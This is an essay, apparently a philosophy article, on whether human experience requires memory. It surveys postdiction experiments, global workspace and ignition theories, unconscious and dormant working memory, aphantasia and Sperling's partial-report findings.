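A similar effect with lines, described in Herzog, Hermens and Öğmen's *Invisibility and interpretation* (2014), is evidence that the colours don't fuse simply because vision is too slow to separate them. Each line consists of two short bars, one above the other, with a slight sideways shift between them. If a line with a shift to the right is immediately followed by a line with a shift to the left, people see one line that is almost straight. But when the second line appears with 12 copies of itself on each side, people can see the first line and judge its shift nearly as well as if it had appeared alone. The visual system must therefore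 have been able to separate the two lines all along. Herzog and his co-authors think that the row of copies forms a group, so the first line stands out separately.

Frank Scharnowski and colleagues used such lines in 2009 to find out how long the separate information lasts. Each line was on the screen for 30 milliseconds. They adjusted the shifts until each person's answers matched each line half the time. Then they applied a magnetic pulse to the back of the head, over the visual cortex, at various delays. Pulses up to about 120 milliseconds after the lines first appeared made the second line dominate people's answers. Later pulses made the first line dominate, up to about 370 milliseconds according to Budson and colleagues. Other descriptions of the experiment put the limit between 360 and 420 milliseconds.

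The brain must still have held separate information about the two lines long after the 60-millisecond display, because a pulse could bias people's answers towards one of them. If the two shifts had already merged, a pulse could only have disturbed the merged result, and people would have gone on matching each line half the time.

The experiment is strong evidence for an unreportable trace lasting about a third of a second. Herzog and his co-authors also conclude that people cannot have had conscious access to the shift before then. That is plausible for the shift, but people may have seen that there was a line well before they saw which way it leaned. They may also have experienced an early version of the shift that the pulse then altered, although they could not have reported it afterwards.

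### Taps, stripes and tingles

In the cutaneous rabbit illusion, which Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick described in 1972, an experimenter gives quick, evenly timed taps to someone's arm. In the version Budson and colleagues describe, five taps land at the wrist, three near the elbow and two near the shoulder. The person feels the taps moving up the arm in small steps, like a rabbit hopping along it. They feel some of the wrist taps partway to the elbow, even though nothing has touched the elbow yet when those taps land.

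Rick Grush, a philosopher who defends a retentional model, interprets the cutaneous rabbit illusion as a case in which people first feel the second tap at the wrist and then forget that they did. Dennett and Kinsbourne would call this an Orwellian reading. Dainton suggests a Stalinesque one, in which the brain revises the tap's location before people feel it. Grush objects that all sensory experience would then have to be delayed all the time, in case later input changed the interpretation.

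These two readings have opposite implications for memory. If Dainton is right, the experience of each tap relies on traces of several taps. If Grush is right, people have a definite experience of a tap at the wrist but lose it within a fraction of a second. So the rabbit may be an example of an experience that leaves almost no trace in the person, even though it seems to tie experience closely to memory.

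An experiment on attention extends the range to nearly half a second. In *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013) tested whether an event after a sight has gone can still determine whether people become conscious of it. According to the Mind Hacks blog post *a retrospective editing of consciousness* (2013), people stared at the middle of a screen with an empty circle on either side. Stripes filled one circle for 50 milliseconds, and people had to say which way the stripes pointed. At some point between 400 milliseconds before the stripes and 400 milliseconds after them, one of the circles dimmed, drawing attention to it. Drawing attention to the circle where the stripes appeared helped people even when the stripes had already vanished.

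Sergent and colleagues concluded that early processing of the stripes can be unconscious, and that the later cue can determine whether people become conscious of them. Alternatively, people may have consciously seen the stripes before the cue, which then kept them from forgetting. In a follow-up experiment, late cues mainly reduced outright guessing and did little to make the other answers more precise. The researchers took this as strong evidence that people consciously saw the stripes more often with the cue, but people also guess when they have seen something and forgotten it.

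preLights' *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone* (2026), a scientist's review of a preprint, describes newer experiments in which people watched a rapid stream of patterns containing a word shown for 12 to 48 milliseconds. About 200 milliseconds after the word vanished, they heard a spoken word. When the two words were related, people were better at detecting and identifying the written word, but no better at saying whether it had been in capitals. When the related word was played before the written one, they were better at judging the capitals too. This makes it less likely that the late cue simply strengthened a fading image of the word, since that image would have included the capitals. It doesn't rule out forgetting, because people often remember what a word was but forget how it looked.

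The best-known estimate of how far consciousness lags behind events comes from experiments on touch. Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1979) produced a tingle in people's hands by stimulating either the hand itself or the part of the cortex that receives signals from it. They had to stimulate the cortex for about half a second before people reported feeling anything. Libet thought that an ordinary touch also takes about half a second to become conscious, and that people don't notice the delay because the brain dates the feeling back to when the first signals arrived.

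Dating an experience back in time sounds paradoxical but need not be, since a diary entry written at night can be about the morning. The half-second figure is more doubtful. The experiment shows how long the stimulation had to continue, not necessarily when the feeling began. An electric current in the cortex is also a poor imitation of a touch, and may need longer to have the same effect. Shorter stimulation may also have caused a slight tingle that people forgot before they could report it.

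### Long unconscious processing, then a percept

The vision scientist Michael Herzog and his colleagues accept that the delays are as long as they appear. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) proposes that seeing happens in two stages. In the first stage, which can last up to 400 milliseconds, the brain unconsciously analyses colour, shape, position and timing in fine detail. When this analysis settles on an interpretation, all the features become conscious at a single moment. The paper compares this to a digital watch that counts the vibrations of its quartz continuously but changes its display once a minute. Unlike the watch, the brain in this model has no fixed rate of updating, and it takes longer to process a difficult scene.

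The two-stage model, in which unconscious analysis is fast and conscious percepts are slow, explains two findings that a simple snapshot theory of vision cannot both explain. People often see two flashes about 40 milliseconds apart as simultaneous, which would fit a theory that vision takes a picture every 40 milliseconds or so. But people can also see movement between flashes only 3 milliseconds apart, which pictures at that rate would miss.

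In the model, the brain also measures how long a stimulus lasts and attaches the duration to the percept as a label, just as it attaches a colour. A line shown for 50 milliseconds does not produce an experience that lasts 50 milliseconds. Herzog and colleagues compare this to telling a friend, in a few seconds, that you spent three days in Tuscany and four in Venice. They leave open whether the experience itself persists until the next percept replaces it or lasts only an instant, with no experience between percepts.

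The two-stage model requires memory, but only before the experience. *Feature integration within discrete time windows* describes a computer version of the model, in which a "memory box" opens when a feature appears at some place and closes when the feature disappears. The box keeps its contents until the end of the period, when the contents of all the boxes combine to form the percept. Husserl's retention differs because it is awareness of something the person has just experienced, whereas on Herzog's account nobody ever experienced what was in the boxes.

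The most recent evidence comes from *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci, 2026). A line appeared in the centre of a screen, further lines followed on either side, and people saw two streams moving outwards. If one line in a stream had a small shift, people saw the shift along the whole stream. When another line had the opposite shift, the two tended to cancel out, and people could not report them separately unless the shifts were more than about 450 milliseconds apart.

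The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people. Starting around 200 milliseconds after each shifted line appeared, a computer could detect it from activity mainly towards the back of the head, even when the two shifts cancelled out. Between about 400 and 600 milliseconds after the start, a different pattern appeared further forward, which was related to whether people gave the right answer. So the brain keeps track of individual events that people cannot report, and the change between the two patterns comes at about the time integration should be ending.

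Menétrey and colleagues caution that the later pattern may reflect people deciding what to answer, and that they cannot infer the exact time of an experience from either pattern. They add that the experiment was not designed to separate phenomenal from access consciousness. Calling the early stage "unconscious" therefore means that people could not report the separate shifts. A theorist who thinks people experience more than they can report could say that they experienced each shift.

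Visual signals take 50 or 60 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the visual cortex, so Michel (2020) finds it easy to believe in 150 milliseconds of unconscious processing. He thinks the longer effects are more of a challenge. Michel and Doerig's *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness* directs that challenge at theories on which people are conscious of a feature once sensory areas have processed it adequately.

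Fleming and Michel have since used postdiction to argue that conscious vision is slow, lagging the world by up to 450 milliseconds according to Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*. Several 2026 replies reject the inference. Phillips, in *Postdiction and the Speed of Consciousness*, argues that postdiction neither sets a lower limit on the speed of consciousness nor shows that awareness is slow. De Jong, in *Conscious vision*, thinks Fleming and Michel's interpretation of the effects rests on conceptual mistakes and makes experience too much like a series of separate steps. Arstila and Railo, in *Too slow to see?*, cite evidence that conscious perception can arise around 200 milliseconds after a stimulus and guide behaviour, and consider the long postdictive effects rare.

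Researchers built these displays to make people combine lines that were not really one thing, so a delay of 400 milliseconds in seeing which way the lines lean doesn't show that people take that long to see a car. Menétrey and colleagues accept that other tasks may involve shorter delays. Even in their kind of display, the delay varies. *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration* found that it gets longer when people have more to process, with a minimum of around 350 milliseconds.

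A rival view is that experience is continuous but blurred, with each moment averaging over the recent past. The two-stage theorists object that people would then see the first shift, then a mixture, then the second, whereas they report only one unchanging line. *Building perception block by block* (Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog, 2019) defends this objection against critics. The objection is good if people could report a first shift that they saw for only a few hundredths of a second. But if such a brief experience would leave nothing to report, they might have had it anyway.

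### Perceiving as remembering

Budson and colleagues go further than Herzog and claim that conscious perception is itself a kind of remembering. Unconscious processes perceive the world, and a person becomes conscious of it only by remembering what those processes took in. On this account, the red and green discs fuse in sensory memory, and about half a second later the person sees yellow by remembering the result. The account also explains how the missing taps are added in the rabbit illusion, because the experience has not happened yet when the later taps arrive. Budson and colleagues take the half-second figure from Libet and say it applies generally only if his result does.

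The theory also covers decisions. In the 1960s, W. Grey Walter gave patients with electrodes in their motor cortex a button that seemed to advance a slide projector, but signals from the electrodes actually moved the slides. The patients said the slide changed just before they decided to press. Budson and colleagues think the decision was unconscious and the patients became conscious of it by remembering it a moment later. They compare the conscious self to a rider whose sunglasses show the world half a second late while the horse finds its own way. The rider can still use the delayed images to plan.

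A professional baseball player has about 125 milliseconds to decide whether to swing, which on this timetable is well before the player consciously sees the pitch. Budson and colleagues can accept this because they think consciousness began as part of episodic memory and doesn't need to keep pace with events.

But it is hard to see what the word "remembering" adds. People normally remember things they have experienced, or at least learned, whereas in this theory the experience of yellow is a memory of a perception that nobody experienced. The word can be used that way, much as someone might be said to remember a face they did not notice at the time. However, Herzog's model explains the yellow disc using the same kind of stored information and a similar delay, without treating the percept as a memory. The disc experiments therefore give no reason to prefer Budson and colleagues' theory.

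The theory would gain support if losing memory reliably meant losing experience. But Budson and colleagues treat sensory, working, episodic and semantic memory as parts of a single "conscious memory system", to which the whole cortex contributes. Someone could lose most of their episodic memory and still have enough of this system to be conscious, so amnesia would not refute the theory. Budson and colleagues admit that some experiments are a problem for them, because people seem to use working memory or something like episodic memory unconsciously. Part of their answer is that such processes don't deserve those names, because working memory is conscious by definition. If so, the link between consciousness and working memory depends partly on how they define working memory.

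Even if the theory is true, people need not remember their experiences, because the memory that the theory requires comes before the experience. An experience of yellow could be a memory of unconscious processing, and the person could then forget the experience immediately.

### From taking time to requiring memory

The experiments may tempt someone to argue like this:

1. Producing a human experience takes time, perhaps as much as half a second.
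2. During that time the brain combines signals that arrived at different moments, so the earlier ones must leave traces.
3. A trace that lasts until the brain uses it is a memory.
4. So no experience could occur without memory.

The first two premises are well supported for vision, apart from the exact length of the delay. Klein's complaint about the word "memory" applies to the third. A kettle boils only because the water keeps the heat it gained earlier, but we don't call that memory. A trace of red that helps to produce yellow may deserve the word more, since it carries information about colour, but the person is not aware of it as a trace of anything.

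The conclusion also goes beyond the premises, because it is about what any experience must involve, while they describe only how human brains produce experiences. Most people would accept that human experience needs a blood supply without thinking that an experience is partly made of blood. An argument that memory is constitutive would have to show that the memory trace is part of the experience or that nothing else could serve the same function.

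The time an experience takes to produce is different from the stretch of time it presents. The experience of the yellow disc may take 400 milliseconds to produce, but it presents one brief flash with no before and after. The experience of a tune presents several seconds, however quickly the brain produces the experience of each note. The case for retention depends on the stretch of time presented, so it would be just as strong if perception were instantaneous.

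Herzog's labels raise a doubt even here. If the brain can attach "50 milliseconds" to a flash, it might attach "falling" to the second note of a doorbell, and the listener would hear the "dong" as falling without retaining any "ding" in experience. The drifting rock beside the waterfall shows that something like this may happen with movement. But listeners seem to be aware of which note came first, and they notice when it is the wrong one. A label detailed enough to include all that would amount to retention.

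The experiments on discs, taps and stripes do not settle this, because they involve fractions of a second and a tune lasts longer. Kent and Wittmann, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, complain that most leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness also concentrate on processes shorter than about 300 milliseconds and do not explain how people experience succession over a few seconds. Marchetti thinks people experience succession because attention picks out one moment after another and working memory joins these moments together.

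## Working memory as a condition of consciousness

Marchetti thinks working memory joins one moment of experience to the next. Other theorists think people experience a sight or sound only if it enters working memory, or at least could. This is a much stronger requirement than temporal integration, because when red and green discs fuse into yellow, the red affects the colour people see, but nobody can hold that red in mind.

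Everyday experience can make working memory seem necessary for consciousness. Someone repeating a phone number to themselves is conscious of it, and if a question distracts them, they forget the number and stop being aware of it at the same time. Stein, Kaiser and Hesselmann (2016) wrote that it is difficult to imagine not being aware of what enters working memory. Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, reply that this would be difficult to imagine even if it happened often, because nobody would notice the contents they were unaware of.

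### A workspace, a gateway and a buffer

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. Specialised processes, such as those that pick out edges or recognise words, do much of the brain's work unconsciously. Baars proposed that information becomes conscious when it enters a central workspace, which holds little information at a time but makes it available to all these processes at once, so that each can use it in its own way. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later proposed that neurons with long connections, many of them in frontal and parietal areas, broadcast this information.

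The workspace closely resembles working memory, since both are small and both supply information for reasoning and speech. But Persuh and colleagues point out that Baars himself did not think everything in working memory had to be conscious. Someone rehearsing a phone number might be conscious only of the digit they are saying.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people experience something when they attend to a representation of it at an intermediate level of processing. Early visual areas register separate edges and spots, and late ones register that something is a cup, whatever the angle. Intermediate areas represent the cup as it looks from where the person is sitting, which is how the person experiences it. Prinz thinks attention makes this representation available to working memory. Availability is enough, so someone can experience a cup at a glance without it ever entering working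 memory. On this view, a creature with no working memory would presumably have no experiences, because its representations could not become available in this way.

Scientific American describes an experiment in which a clown rode a unicycle around a courtyard. Three-quarters of the people who crossed the courtyard while using their phones failed to notice the clown. This is some evidence that experience depends on attention, but some of those people may have seen the clown and forgotten it.

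Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed an influential model of working memory in 1974, with a central executive that directs attention, a phonological loop that maintains the sounds of words by silently repeating them, and a visuospatial sketchpad that holds images and positions. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer, which combines information from the other stores and from long-term memory, so that someone can imagine an elephant playing ice hockey. Allen, Baddeley and Hitch renamed it the awareness buffer in *Awareness as the heart of working memory* (2026). They think people are aware at any moment of exactly what this buffer holds. The loop and the sketchpad hold information outside awareness, and it enters the buffer when it stands out or when the person needs it.

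Global workspace theorists often treat the conscious workspace and working memory as the same thing. Allen and colleagues say their model differs because its conscious part is only one component of working memory. They also say that the buffer provides access consciousness, and that phenomenal awareness probably feeds into it. If it does, some experience may occur outside the buffer, and being in the buffer would then not be a constitutive requirement for experience.

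At first, the only evidence linking the buffer to consciousness came from studies of mental imagery. Allen and colleagues now also cite experiments on attention, in which people saw several coloured shapes and were told that some were worth more points. They remembered the valuable shapes better and the others worse, but the total amount they remembered did not change. This is good evidence that people can choose what to keep in working memory, but weaker evidence about experience, because they may have experienced the less valuable shapes just as fully and then forgotten them.

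### From a flash to ignition

Dehaene's version of the workspace theory gives the most detailed account of how something becomes conscious. Suppose a dot flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, followed at once by a mask, a pattern that makes the dot harder to see. The higher the dot's contrast, the more strongly visual areas respond to it. If the response is weak, it dies away and the person reports seeing nothing. If it is strong enough, it sets off ignition, in which distant groups of neurons excite one another and keep the activity going after the dot has disappeared. The person can then name the dot's position, think about it or point to it.

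Dehaene thinks that ignition is all-or-none, whereas the earlier response is a matter of degree. In his 2026 lecture *Relation entre conscience et mémoire de travail*, he described a test of this in monkeys that he and his colleagues had not yet published. Three monkeys saw dots at two locations, each shown for 17 milliseconds and followed by a mask, and had to reproduce the sequence. One pattern of activity in the prefrontal cortex grew steadily with the dots' contrast. The patterns that stored the locations in working memory switched on sharply, and only when the monkey went on to answer correctly. When the monkey made a mistake, the dot still affected the first pattern, but no information about it reached the working-memory patterns.

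Sometimes the screen showed no dots. The monkeys answered anyway, and the first pattern already showed raised activity for the location they chose, which then passed into working memory. Dehaene suggests that the animals may have hallucinated a dot there.

He is unsure whether the first pattern is an unconscious stage in which locations compete to become conscious or reflects a fleeting consciousness of having seen something vague. In the second case, the monkeys had an experience before anything reached working memory, and even when nothing did.

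Dehaene is much clearer about what happens after ignition. He expects ignition, "even if briefly", whenever someone consciously perceives something, even if they have no task and nothing to remember. The brain can then prolong the activity for as long as the person needs, and this prolonged activity is working memory. Conscious perception therefore does not require maintenance over seconds. On this theory, a driver who glances at a deer and immediately thinks of something else was conscious of the deer, although they never held it in mind.

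In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) directly compared perceiving with remembering. A small square flashed, and people either said at once whether they had seen it or had to remember its position for a few seconds. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and trained a computer to tell from these recordings whether people had seen the square. In both tasks, the recordings for seen and unseen squares diverged from about 300 milliseconds after the flash. A computer trained on one task also worked on the other, but only for about the first second. So remembering the square began much like seeing it, and other processes then took over.

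On global workspace theory, consciousness does require some retention, because the neural activity must outlast the flash and sustain itself long enough to spread. This is a better candidate for a constitutive requirement than the stored colours and shapes in Herzog's model, which the brain uses before any experience occurs. On Dehaene's theory, being conscious of the dot consists in this sustained activity. But anyone who accepts Block's distinction can reply that ignition only gives people access to an experience that may have begun earlier.

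| Theory | What makes something conscious | Can something be in working memory unconsciously? |
|---|---|---|
| Baars | Entering the global workspace | Yes |
| Dehaene | Ignition, however brief | Only while it is dormant |
| Prinz | Attention that makes it available to working memory | No |
| Allen and colleagues | Being in the awareness buffer | Yes, in the other stores |

### Remembering something unseen

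In 2011, Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto reported that people could remember things they said they had not seen. They showed people a striped patch for about 17 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Up to five seconds later, people saw a second, easily visible patch and judged which way it was tilted compared with the first. They then rated how well they had seen the first patch on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4. When they gave a rating of 1, their tilt judgments were still slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing, even when a distracting patch had appeared between the two.

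Trübutschek and colleagues used a harder test and found a much larger effect. A square flashed in one of 20 positions around a circle, followed by a mask. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, 17 people said where the square had been and then how well they had seen it. They were right 69.1% of the time when they said they had seen the square and 22.4% when they said they had not, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy for unseen squares was still 21.1% after the full four seconds, and showing a visible decoy during the delay made no difference.

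In a second experiment, people first memorised either one digit or five. They chose the exact position of unseen squares 25.6% of the time. Keeping five digits in mind made their memory for unseen squares less precise, but did not change how often they chose a position near the right one. This suggests that the unconscious memory shares some resources with ordinary working memory.

People can also retain more than one unseen item. Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019), in *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, showed 38 people two squares, one after the other, and tested them 2.5 seconds later. When people said they had seen neither, they still placed the first square within two positions of its correct location 52.5% of the time and the second 49.7%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They showed no significant tendency to swap the two, so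 they had retained the order as well as the locations.

### Did people really see nothing?

The main objection is that some of the "unseen" squares and patches were faintly seen. Stein and colleagues point out that people differ in how sure they must be before they say they saw something. A cautious person may give a faint impression a rating of 1. In Soto's experiments, people said they had seen the patch in about half the trials, so a few mislabelled glimpses in the other trials could account for a small effect.

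Persuh and colleagues make the same objection to the 2017 experiment, and add that a square nobody sees can make the mask that follows look brighter on one side. People might use that difference to choose a position while truthfully saying that they never saw a square.

Both sets of critics would rather test whether people can detect the stimulus at all than ask how well they saw it. But anyone who can locate a square four times as often as chance has detected something about it, so no experiment that asks people directly what they remember could pass this test. Persuh and colleagues therefore recommend an indirect measure of memory. In a 2014 experiment by Pan and colleagues, people tried to keep in mind a face hidden by a mask, and a detection test gave no sign that they could see it. They were still quicker to notice a matching face when it later came into view. Persuh and colleagues reply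 that people did not have to do anything with the hidden face, so a simpler kind of memory than working memory may have been enough.

Soto and Silvanto (2016), in *Is conscious awareness needed for all working memory processes?*, answer that requiring zero sensitivity makes it less likely that there is any unconscious signal to find. This is a fair point, because a patch too weak to detect may also be too weak to remember, whether or not memory needs consciousness.

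In *How best to study the function of consciousness?*, Samaha (2015) suggests getting around the problem by comparing two displays that people judge equally accurately, even though they report seeing one more clearly. If working memory relies on conscious experience, people should remember the clearer one better. Samaha and colleagues later ran a version of this experiment using confidence ratings instead of visibility ratings, and found no difference in memory. Persuh and colleagues note that working memory might still require some consciousness, even if more of it doesn't help.

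Prinz also objects that people in Soto's experiments did as well after five seconds as after shorter delays, whereas working memory usually starts to fade at around four. He suspects that they held the patch in a different short-term store, which can keep a lot of detail for a few seconds. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the effect may have been priming, in which an earlier stimulus speeds or biases a later response. Working memory is supposed to let people manipulate what it holds, but Soto's experiments didn't require this.

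The best evidence against mislabelling comes from the brain recordings that Trübutschek and colleagues made in 2017. When people had seen the square, brain rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second weakened and stayed weak throughout the delay. When people said they had not seen it, the recordings looked almost the same as when there was no square, even if they went on to choose the right place. If those correct choices had come from glimpses mislabelled as unseen, the rhythms should have weakened as they did for seen squares.

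The recordings also count against the idea that people guessed a position straight away and then consciously remembered their guess. The researchers could detect people's eventual choice during much of the delay when they had seen the square, but only around the time of the response when they had not. Trübutschek and colleagues admit that one of their comparisons was too noisy to be conclusive, but the evidence as a whole makes both explanations unlikely.

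People rated the square's visibility only after the delay and after choosing a position, so they could have glimpsed it and then forgotten it. Neither side discusses this possibility. The recordings are some evidence against it, because they cover the moment of the flash and show no ignition for squares that people rated as unseen. But they rule out a forgotten experience only if every experience comes with ignition, which is one of the claims in dispute.

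### Dormant memory

If people can remember an unseen square for four seconds, the brain must retain its position while showing almost no sign of doing so. One explanation is dormant memory, which Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks described in a 2008 model. When the neurons that represent a position fire, the synapses connecting them become stronger for a few seconds. Even if the neurons then fall silent, a later signal unrelated to that position, such as a prompt to answer, activates them more easily than any other group.

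Trübutschek and colleagues simulated their experiment with a network of this kind. When the mask was weak, the neurons for the square's position fired again from time to time during the delay, as they seemed to do in people who had seen the square. When the mask was stronger than a critical level, they stayed silent until the prompt, but the network still chose the right area more often than chance. With the mask close to the critical level and some random noise, 4,000 runs split almost equally between the two patterns.

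Working memory involves manipulating information as well as storing it. *Probing the limits of activity-silent non-conscious working memory* (Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could manipulate the position of a square they hadn't seen. On each trial, a square flashed in one of 24 positions on a circle. Halfway through a three-second delay, a symbol indicated whether to report the original position or the one 120 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise from it. People did better than chance on the rotation task even when they hadn't seen the square.

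The brain recordings suggest that this manipulation was not unconscious, although it looks that way from behaviour alone. Before the symbol appeared, the rhythms weakened much more for seen squares than for unseen ones. After it appeared, they weakened strongly for both. At about the same time, a position became detectable in the recordings and then moved to the place people were about to choose. CEA, the French research organisation behind the work, concluded in *Put your activity-silent non-conscious working memory to work* (2019) that storage needs neither consciousness nor persistent activity, while manipulation is accompanied by both. Dehaene now says that people cannot mentally manipulate a dormant memory.

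This conclusion is plausible, but it depends on treating weakened rhythms as a sign of consciousness. They might also be a sign of effort, because moving a position 120 degrees around a circle is hard whether or not the person saw where it started. People also probably rotated a conscious guess about where the square was, rather than a conscious experience of the square, since the researchers describe the position in the recordings as the person's guess. Someone can consciously think "perhaps top left" without any experience of having seen something there.

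Evidence from monkeys suggests that even ordinary, conscious memories may be dormant some of the time. Dehaene describes a 2024 experiment by Panichello and colleagues, in which three monkeys saw a location for 50 milliseconds and had to remember it for about a second and a half. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the prefrontal cortex. When averaged over many attempts, the neurons' firing seemed to last throughout the delay. On single attempts, the whole recorded group switched together between an "on" state, in which its firing carried information about the location, and an "off" state, in which the remaining activity carried none.

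Panichello and colleagues also found evidence of changes in the synapses. The strength of the connection between some pairs of neurons depended on which location the monkey was remembering. Pairs that had fired together when the location appeared were more likely than chance to have strengthened connections during the "off" state. These results closely match what the 2008 model predicted, but they do not rule out that neurons in other parts of the brain kept firing while those in the prefrontal cortex were silent.

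If people's brains do the same, someone who keeps a phone number in mind for ten seconds may be conscious of it only in bursts. Dehaene accepts that a memory is unconscious while it is dormant, even if it becomes active again a moment later. People don't notice gaps, but like Blackmore's students, they can only look for them by checking, which brings the number back to mind.

Dehaene also predicts that anything *active* in working memory can be consciously reported. *Tracking the Unconscious* (Gambarota, Luria and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that seems to contradict this. Twenty-four people judged whether a striped patch matched one shown about a second earlier, which they did not always see. When they said they had not seen how the first patch was tilted, they were right 56.4% of the time. On these trials, an electrical signal that normally reflects how much people are holding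 in visual working memory was stronger when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly.

The result is weaker than it appears. Only 14 people provided enough usable recordings, and they did not do significantly better than chance with unseen patches. A similar signal also appeared when only the masks were shown. Gambarota and colleagues say that the finding needs replication. They think the signal reflects people trying to do the task, but if so, it is poor evidence that participants' brains were actively holding the tilt of an unseen patch.

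### Storage without experience

Suppose that people do store the positions of squares they never experienced. This would tell us something about the relation between consciousness and working memory, but not whether consciousness requires working memory. Two claims are easy to confuse:

1. Anything in working memory is experienced.
2. Anything experienced is in working memory.

An unseen square that someone remembers is in working memory but was never experienced. It is a counterexample to the first claim, that everything in working memory is conscious, but not to the second, that everything conscious is in working memory. Only the second claim makes working memory a requirement for consciousness, and refuting it would take an experience that was never in working memory. Evidence might come from brief displays in which people seem to see more than they can report, or from patients whose short-term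 memory is badly damaged.

Allen and colleagues mention another candidate, attribute amnesia. People who have just used a feature of an item to make a response often cannot say what it was when a surprise question follows immediately. They attended to the feature and presumably experienced it. If it never entered working memory, the second claim is false. But it may have entered and been discarded once it was no longer useful, and Allen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Prinz could accept either, because he requires only that the feature was available to working memory.

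The unseen squares refute the view that consciousness and working memory are the same thing, unless its defenders narrow what counts as working memory. Trübutschek and colleagues narrow it by arguing that if people can only store unseen information and not manipulate it, it should count as short-term memory instead. This is reasonable, since the usual definition already included manipulation. But if theorists reserve "working memory" for memories that are active and reportable, then "experience requires working memory" amounts to saying that people can report whatever they experience. That is a claim about access, and Block's question of whether experience can occur without access is still unanswered.

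The squares are also a problem for the second claim. If working memory can hold one square consciously and another unconsciously, something other than storage must make the first one conscious. Dehaene says it is ignition, and Prinz says it is a certain kind of attention. Once theorists have identified that factor, they need a separate reason to think that storage matters too. Dehaene doesn't offer one for storage over seconds, because he doesn't think consciousness requires it.

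### Aphantasia

Aphantasia provides another argument against equating consciousness with working memory. People with aphantasia see normally but cannot form mental images at will, and they report nothing visual when asked to picture an apple. Yet they generally do about as well as other people on tests of visual working memory, such as remembering the tilt of a patch for a few seconds.

The argument is that people with aphantasia must be holding visual information in working memory during the delay, because they answer correctly when the second patch appears. Yet they report no visual experience of the first patch while they wait, so visual information can be in working memory without visual experience. Unlike the experiments with masks, this argument doesn't depend on people failing to see a faint flash, because they can see the first patch clearly.

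A defender of the link can reply that these people remember the patch in some other form. They might think "ten to two", as on a clock face, or keep their hand ready to tilt at the same angle. They would then be conscious of the words or the hand, and their working memory would hold nothing unconscious. People with aphantasia often describe strategies like these. But some patches are hard to describe precisely, and it would be surprising if the substitutes always worked as well as images.

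Aphantasia is the smallest problem for Allen and colleagues, because they already think the visuospatial sketchpad holds information outside awareness. But it makes their original evidence look less general, since that evidence came from people rating how vivid their mental images were, and some people have no mental images.

Like the unseen squares, aphantasia is a case of memory without experience, because the person has the memory but not the image. It isn't an example of someone having a visual experience with nothing in working memory.

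### Being partly in working memory

All these arguments assume that something is either in working memory or not. Taylor, who wrote the essay on working memory in Scientific American, rejected that assumption in 2026. He thinks some information is fully in working memory and some is clearly outside it, with a large grey area in between. On this view, a patch that appears for 17 milliseconds leaves information in the grey area, so Soto's experiment would not show that something fully in working memory can be unconscious.

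Taylor adds that if consciousness is closely linked to working memory, there may also be a grey area between being conscious and not. The link could then still hold in a looser form, with things becoming more conscious the more fully they are in working memory. The ratings fit this quite well. In the 2017 experiment, people located squares more accurately as their ratings rose from a glimpse to a clear view, and in Gambarota's experiment accuracy rose at every step of the scale. Soto and Silvanto also think visual awareness is gradual.

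Recordings from Dehaene's monkeys support the opposite view, because the activity that stored locations in working memory either switched on or did not. Averaged results from people can look gradual even when each attempt is all-or-none, as when someone sees a square clearly on some attempts and not at all on others. Supporting Taylor's view would require evidence of partial storage on single attempts, where the recordings currently favour Dehaene.

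The proposal also risks being untestable. If a researcher finds that people remember something they did not experience, a defender can always say that it was only partly in working memory. To avoid this, Taylor would need a way to measure how far something is in working memory without relying on how conscious people are of it. Precision might work, since people remember unseen squares less precisely than seen ones. But people also have vague memories of some things they saw clearly, such as the exact shade of a friend's coat, so the precision of a memory doesn't always match how conscious the person was of what they saw.

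## Whether people experience more than working memory holds

The best-known possible examples of experiences that never enter working memory come from briefly flashed displays of items. People can list only about four of the items, but they insist that they saw nearly all of them. If they are right, experience overflows working memory, meaning that people experience more than working memory can hold.

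### Sperling's letters

Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, noted that people shown brief displays claim to have "seen more than they can remember". Asking them to report everything they saw could not test this claim, because they could not report what they had forgotten. He therefore borrowed a method from schoolteachers, who ask a few questions that students could not have predicted and treat the answers as a sample of everything the students know.

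In the hardest version of the experiment, five people saw a grid of twelve characters for 50 milliseconds. The grid had three rows of four, each mixing letters and digits. When Sperling asked for the whole grid, people wrote down an average of 4.3 characters correctly. On other trials he asked for only one row, and sounded a tone as the grid disappeared to indicate which one. A high tone meant the top row, a medium tone the middle row, and a low tone the bottom row.

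People then got about three of the four characters right. They could not have known which row Sperling would choose, so they must have had about three available from each of the other rows too. He therefore multiplied the average score on one row by the number of rows:

characters available = average correct in the chosen row × number of rows ≈ 3.03 × 3 ≈ 9.1

So just after the grid disappeared, people had information about nine of its twelve characters, twice as many as they could write down. They could not have done this by guessing which row would be tested. Someone who prepared only for the top row would get four characters right on a third of the trials and almost none on the rest, an average of about 1.3 per trial. Multiplying that by the three rows gives an estimate of only four characters.

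The surplus had nearly disappeared when the tone came a second after the grid. People got 38% of the row right, equivalent to about 4.6 characters from the whole grid, hardly more than they could write down without a tone.

A glowing ember leaves a visible trail when someone swings it on a stick in the dark, and the review *Visual memory* (2026) groups such fading images with the trace that Sperling's participants used. But Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), distinguishes an experience that continues after the stimulus has gone, like the trail, from information that stays in the brain and that a person can still use. Psychologists often treat the two as one. Sperling's scores measure the information, and researchers dispute whether people also experienced all nine characters.

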